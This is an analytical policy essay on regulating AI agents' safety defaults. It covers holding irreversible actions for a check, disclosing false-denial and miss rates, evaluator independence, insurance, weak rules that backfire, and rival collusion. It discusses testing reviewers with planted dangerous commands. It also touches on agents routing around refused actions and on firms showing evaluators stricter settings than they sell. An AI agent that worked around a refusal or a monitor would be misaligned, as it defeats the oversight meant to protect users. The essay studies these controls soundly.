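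Microsoft has drafted a voluntary code for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the code would require a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code will need to define "workaround", since Claude Code and Codex both direct an agent whose action is refused to look for a safer route. The code also wouldn't bind Microsoft's rivals, which could still sell agents that finish the task.

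### Holding only what can't be undone

A rule can change the two-firm game by raising s, by banning the fail-open default for both firms, or by reducing the number of customers a cautious firm loses to refusals. A common minimum standard for irreversible actions would ban the fail-open default for those actions only. Every agent would have to hold deletions of data that has no backup, payments and public posts until they passed a check, but firms could set looser defaults for all other actions.

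Suppose irreversible actions cause three-quarters of the harm in the game, or 6 of the 8 per customer, but only a tenth of the interruptions. If both firms hold these actions and let the rest through, total harm falls from 800 to 200, and users keep nine-tenths of the gain from fewer interruptions, or 4.5 of the 5 per customer. Society is then 250 better off than with two fail-closed firms, whereas it was 300 worse off when both firms let everything through.

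Many firms would fail closed on irreversible actions without a law. Letting those actions through as well would win a firm only two more customers, and at s = 0.25 its profit would fall from 475 to 416. It would gain only if s were below about 0.065. So the rule would matter most for firms that couldn't pay for a disaster, like the $50 million company whose s was 0.05. An expected penalty of 5 a year would make that firm comply, compared with 180 for a rule that made it fail closed on everything. These figures depend on the invented shares, but a narrow rule should be easier to enforce wherever a few rare actions cause most of the damage.

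An inspector would have to test whether the actions a firm calls reversible really are, for example by letting the agent delete test files and timing their recovery. A firm might count an email as reversible because the product has a recall button. If the rule exempted small payments, the firm could split a $5,000 payment into fifty of them. It could also ask the user to approve all deletions at the start of a session. Unless the rule sets a minimum standard for the check, a firm could comply by using a reviewer that approves everything.

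### Relief for a good record

European rules let payment firms skip a customer check as long as their fraud stays low. A similar rule could let an agent skip the hold on some kinds of action as long as its measured harm stays low. Firms with poor records would lose the fail-open default and so would have a reason to buy a better check.

A reviewer might cost a firm 120 a year and cut the harm per customer from 8 to 1. At s = 0.25, two fail-open firms earn 400 each, and neither buys the reviewer because it would save only 87.5 in liability. If regulation allowed only firms with the reviewer to be fail-open, a firm that bought it alone would earn 562.5 instead of 500. A firm whose rival already had it would earn 367.5 by buying it too and 300 by staying fail-closed. Both firms would therefore buy it, and total harm would fall to 100. Each would then earn less than the 500 it would make if neither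 could be fail-open, so the industry may well prefer a ban on fail-open defaults with no exception for firms that have the reviewer.

The regulator has to measure harm per action, which is much harder for agents than for card payments. Bank customers notice missing money, but nobody may notice that an agent has copied a password to the wrong place. Someone would therefore have to review a random sample of the agents' actions. Finding no harm in 300,000 actions would give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, but reviewing them at half a minute each would take 2,500 hours.

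Testing a reviewer with planted dangerous commands takes less effort. If it stops all of 300 planted commands, testers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such commands, though only for the kinds of danger they thought of. Neither method would reveal much about a disaster that happens once in ten million actions.

If a regulator scored agents by harm per action, a firm could improve its score by making its agent take more steps. An agent that makes two harmless calls where one would be enough roughly halves its harm per action without becoming safer, so the regulator should measure harm per finished task. It should also score payments, deletions and messages separately, because otherwise a firm could offset a bad record on payments with millions of safe file edits.

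### Publishing both error rates

A disclosure rule doesn't change the borne share, s, and keeps both defaults legal, but it may change how many customers a permissive firm wins. In the two-firm game, moving ten customers back to the cautious firm halved the s needed to make failing closed the better choice outright. But if firms published only their false denials, customers would have another reason to choose the permissive product, and the s needed would rise.

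So a law should require developers to report both rates from the same test. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would already require a public report on each new model's capabilities, restrictions and risks, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That report could include both rates for each agent the developer sells, backed by a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

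The test needs a common set of harmless and dangerous tasks that the vendors haven't seen. Testers should run it on the setting that customers receive, and again whenever the vendor changes the reviewer's instructions. The set also has to be large, because a reviewer that misses 10 of 100 dangerous commands could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. With a test of that size, differences in vendors' rankings would often be due to chance.

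Vendors could game the definitions of false denials and missed harms. One might count a false denial only if the agent's retry also failed. Another might treat every vague instruction as permission, and so record a deletion nobody wanted as an authorised action rather than a missed harm. Even accurate figures would do little to protect third parties.

### Who picks the evaluator?

The choice of evaluator affects whether other rules work, although it doesn't change the game directly. At s = 0.25, a rule requiring fail-closed defaults needs an expected penalty above 100 a year. If the fine is 400 and evaluators report half of all violations, the expected penalty is 200 and both firms comply. If firms choose their own evaluators and only a tenth of violations are reported, the expected penalty is 40 and both firms break the rule. In Gujarat, randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally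 and re-checking their work together cut false pollution readings by about 80%.

The American proposals differ a good deal on this point. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. That condition is too weak because, like New York's fixed-price garages, an evaluator with a fixed fee still has a reason to be lenient if the developer decides whom to hire next year.

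Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to Capitol Releases. Competition could improve the verifiers' work if the government or an insurer chose among them. If developers chose, the market would look more like vehicle testing in Chile, where tests became easier to pass once a second tester arrived. Accountability for outcomes would help only with harms that appear soon and can be traced to a verifier's mistake.

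SAFE avoids this problem by using government evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch. It also warns that an approval requirement is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set by the government rather than the companies.

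The regulator should measure how often a second, unannounced test confirms an evaluator's findings. Some tests should use accounts bought anonymously, because a developer could show evaluators a stricter setting than the one it sells. The developer could also offer evaluators well-paid jobs later, and assigning evaluators at random doesn't remove that temptation.

### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance can raise s for a firm that could never pay for its worst accident. The $50 million company discussed earlier has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a $1 billion loss. If the law made it carry $500 million of cover, its victims could collect up to $550 million. If the premium also fully reflected the risk of each default, s would rise from 0.05 to 0.55, just enough to make failing closed the better choice.

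If the premium is the same for both defaults, the victims still get the money, but s stays at 0.05 because loosening the default costs the company nothing extra. If the premium reflects half of the difference, s is about 0.3 and both firms in the game still choose fail-open. The insurer therefore has to measure the setting in use throughout the year, including overrides, because a company could show a strict setting at renewal and loosen it a week later.

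The firm might also move the agent into a small subsidiary that carries only the legal minimum, or buy from whichever insurer asks the fewest questions. Insurers currently offer limits of up to $50 million, a tenth of what this example needs. If the law required more cover than insurers would sell, small firms would have to leave the market, including cautious ones.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

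Several firms often share the work of making an agent safe, and a rule aimed at one of them changes what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that first builds a general-purpose AI system and a deploying firm that then adapts it for a particular use. Each firm pays for the safety and performance it adds, and they share the revenue from the finished product.

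A simple example with invented numbers shows how a safety floor can backfire. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 1, which two firms split equally, and adding x units costs a firm x². Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 units, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

| Required safety | Developer adds | Deploying firm adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deploying firm's profit |
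|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deploying firm must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.30, deploying firm 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A safety floor of 0.40 makes the finished product less safe, even though the product already reaches 0.50 without the rule. The floor guarantees that the deploying firm will bring the product up to 0.40 whatever it receives from the developer, so the developer can add nothing, save its costs and still collect half of the revenue.

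With suitable safety floors on both firms, each can spend more because it knows the other will too, and both firms' profits rise. Laufer and colleagues prove that the two effects exist for a broad class of games with quadratic costs like these. A floor backfires only if it is at or below the safety level the market would have reached anyway, and never if it binds the developer alone.

For agents, the danger is a rule that requires hospitals or banks to add an approval step but requires nothing of the model's developer. The developer might then spend less on training the model to respect limits, and the approval step might catch little. The three US bills focus on frontier developers, so they should be less likely to have this effect.

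The economic model leaves out competition between developers. A bank that had to make up for an unsafe AI model could switch to a supplier that did more of the safety work, which would discourage developers from free-riding. The economic model also treats safety as one quantity that both firms can add to. A deploying firm can restrict an agent's access to its files, but it can't easily retrain an AI model that misreads instructions.

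### Rivals the rule doesn't reach

The obvious objection to any national rule is that customers can switch to agents that don't follow it. OpenClaw, which Genasci Smith and colleagues describe as designed without safety guardrails, is already available, and a developer abroad could offer something similar to anyone with an internet connection.

Suppose a rule requires two firms to fail closed but doesn't cover a third, which fails open. If customers prefer the third firm to each of the others by 7 to 3, it wins about 54 of the 100 customers and causes harm of about 430, little more than half of the 800 that three fail-open firms would cause. But the two firms that obey the rule keep only 23 customers each, and they will complain to legislators about the customers they lose.

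Governments can also regulate the users. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that the Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. If 40 of the 100 customers worked in organisations that could not use the outside agent, the agent would win about 32 of the remaining 60 and the harm would fall to about 260.

Regulators could also put the fail-closed default in the services that agents connect to. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard created by Anthropic that makes authorization optional. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that "what the standards permit by default the ecosystem does by default". If banks and code-hosting services refused any agent without a limited, revocable permission, they would block permissive agents from anywhere, though those agents could still act without restriction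 on their owners' computers.

### Rules that outlast the check they require

A law passed in 2025 might reasonably have required a person to approve every shell command. Anthropic's 1,053 testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than its automated reviewer did, so such a law could have made the weaker check mandatory. Claude Code's auto mode went from preview to default in five months, whereas most of SAFE's measures would need 18 months to take effect.

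Freedman makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act: "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." A legislature could instead require a result and let the regulator update the test each year. For example, it could require that an agent's checks stop a given share of planted dangerous actions. A firm could then meet the standard with human review, a model or a fixed rule.

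However, a rule about results is only as good as its test, and there is no agreed test for agents yet. Until there is one, regulators may have to require specific safeguards, because an inspector can check whether they are present. Sandboxes and tested backups seem safer to require than approval prompts, since they don't depend on a tired person's attention. Putting an expiry date on the requirement would force legislators to reconsider it.

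### Agreements between rivals

At s = 0.25, each firm in the game would earn 100 more if both could promise to stay fail-closed. Antitrust law may prevent them from signing such an agreement, because it restricts deals between competitors that limit what they offer customers. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

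There is good reason for the law to treat agreements between the firms with suspicion. The agreement creates 300 in value if users value each avoided interruption at 5, but destroys 400 if they value it at 12. The firms gain 100 in either case, so their support for an agreement is no evidence that it benefits anyone else.

Rivals can also agree to be less careful. *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies how BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen did this with diesel cars. Large diesel cars could meet a new European limit on nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid into the exhaust, but the fluid tank took up space in the boot. The three carmakers agreed to keep the tanks small and to refill them only at the yearly service, so the cars had to use too little fluid.

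The average tank in the study held 16 litres, about 13 fewer than compliance required. A large enough tank would have added about €550 to the cost of each car, at an estimated €42 per litre, and buyers valued the space it would have taken up at another €231. On the road, diesel cars emitted three times the legal limit on average.

Any of the three carmakers could have fitted small tanks alone, but acting together was less risky. Small tanks looked less suspicious when competitors had them too. No participant had a reason to report the others, and a scandal that hit all three would damage each one's reputation less. The carmakers could also expect a national regulator to hesitate before punishing so much of an important industry. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that coordination cut the firms' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what they would have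 done otherwise. After counting the benefits to carmakers and buyers, society lost between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion.

In July 2021 the European Commission found that Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler had broken competition law, its first such finding about an agreement to limit technical development. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. Alé-Chilet and colleagues put the fines at €2.7 billion and consider that enough to make up for the damage, but €875 million is below even their lowest estimate of the damage. The promise of immunity for the first firm to confess may have mattered more than the fines, because it gave each member a reason to report the others.

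AI developers could coordinate in the same way without mentioning safety. They might agree that reviewing every payment is impractical, or adopt a lenient test as the industry standard. If courts treated common practice as reasonable care, each developer would be better protected from lawsuits than if it alone had loosened its safeguards.

Congress is considering a narrow antitrust exception for companies that warn each other about AI threats. The July 2026 bill is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, according to the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). That act shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyberattacks. A similar shield would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a new way of hijacking agents, but it would not obviously cover a joint decision about which actions both companies' agents should refuse.

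Developers can avoid much of the legal risk by asking a government to set the standard. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, made a similar request in July, asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If developers write a standard themselves, it should be public and set only a minimum, so that any member can be stricter. The carmakers' agreement, by contrast, was secret and limited how large a tank each would fit.
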